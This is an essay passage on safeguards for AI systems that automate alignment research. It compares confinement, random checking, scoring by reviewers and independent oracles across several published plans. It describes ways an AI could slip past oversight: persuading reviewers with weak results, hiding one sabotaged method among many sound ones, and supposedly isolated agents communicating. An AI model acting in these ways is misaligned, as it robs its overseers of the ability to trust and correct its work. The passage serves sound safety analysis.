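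Delegating research is much easier when the results can be checked reliably, as some can in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A reader can rely on a verified proof without trusting its author, provided the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Most alignment research has no equivalent of Lean, because nobody has formally defined what it means for a system to do what people want.

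### Reviewers instead of walls

Carlsmith distinguishes between limiting what an AI system can do and shaping its motivations. Microscope AI and STEM AI rely mainly on limits. Leike's plan and OpenAI's plans rely more on training, with people reviewing the output.

Microscope AI is stricter than the *answers only* safeguard, because the model doesn't even answer questions. Ngo's planner keeps the safeguard unchanged. OpenAI's 2022 plan also kept it at first, when a language model could only propose research. The safeguard no longer applies once a system runs its own experiments, though people may still decide which results to use.

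In STEM AI, confinement means limiting what the system thinks about, as Hubinger's sandbox does, whereas Armstrong's bunker limits what the oracle can reach. Automated researchers need computers, data and software. Their developers can isolate them from the outside world, but they need to test that isolation too, since METR found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

None of the plans keeps *narrow output*, because a research report or a new training method can't be picked from a short list of permitted answers. Hubinger suggested something close to *reset* for STEM AI, which would produce each answer without regard to what happens afterwards. An AI that works on one problem for days has to remember what it did, and its notes are the kind of outside memory that worried Alfour.

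The plans of 2022 and 2023 don't use *counterfactual scoring*, since reviewers read the research they score. An automated researcher can therefore score higher by making weak results persuasive. Sandwiching partly protects against this while there are experts to check the work, because their verdict doesn't depend on the people the model has learned to please.

*Random checking* matters most in these plans. The supervisor in Christiano's proposal judges a random sample of decisions, and reviewers who can read only 1 per cent of a system's research must also sample it. Armstrong's limitation is more serious here, because a single sabotaged method among thousands of sound ones could be used to train the next system.

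*Comparison of separate oracles* would help against sabotage if the reviewing systems came from different developers and could not communicate. Christiano's supervisor could not be one of these reviewers, because it is part of the same model as the planner. The Superalignment team planned to test its checks on deliberately misaligned models, which would show whether the checks catch faults that people know how to create.
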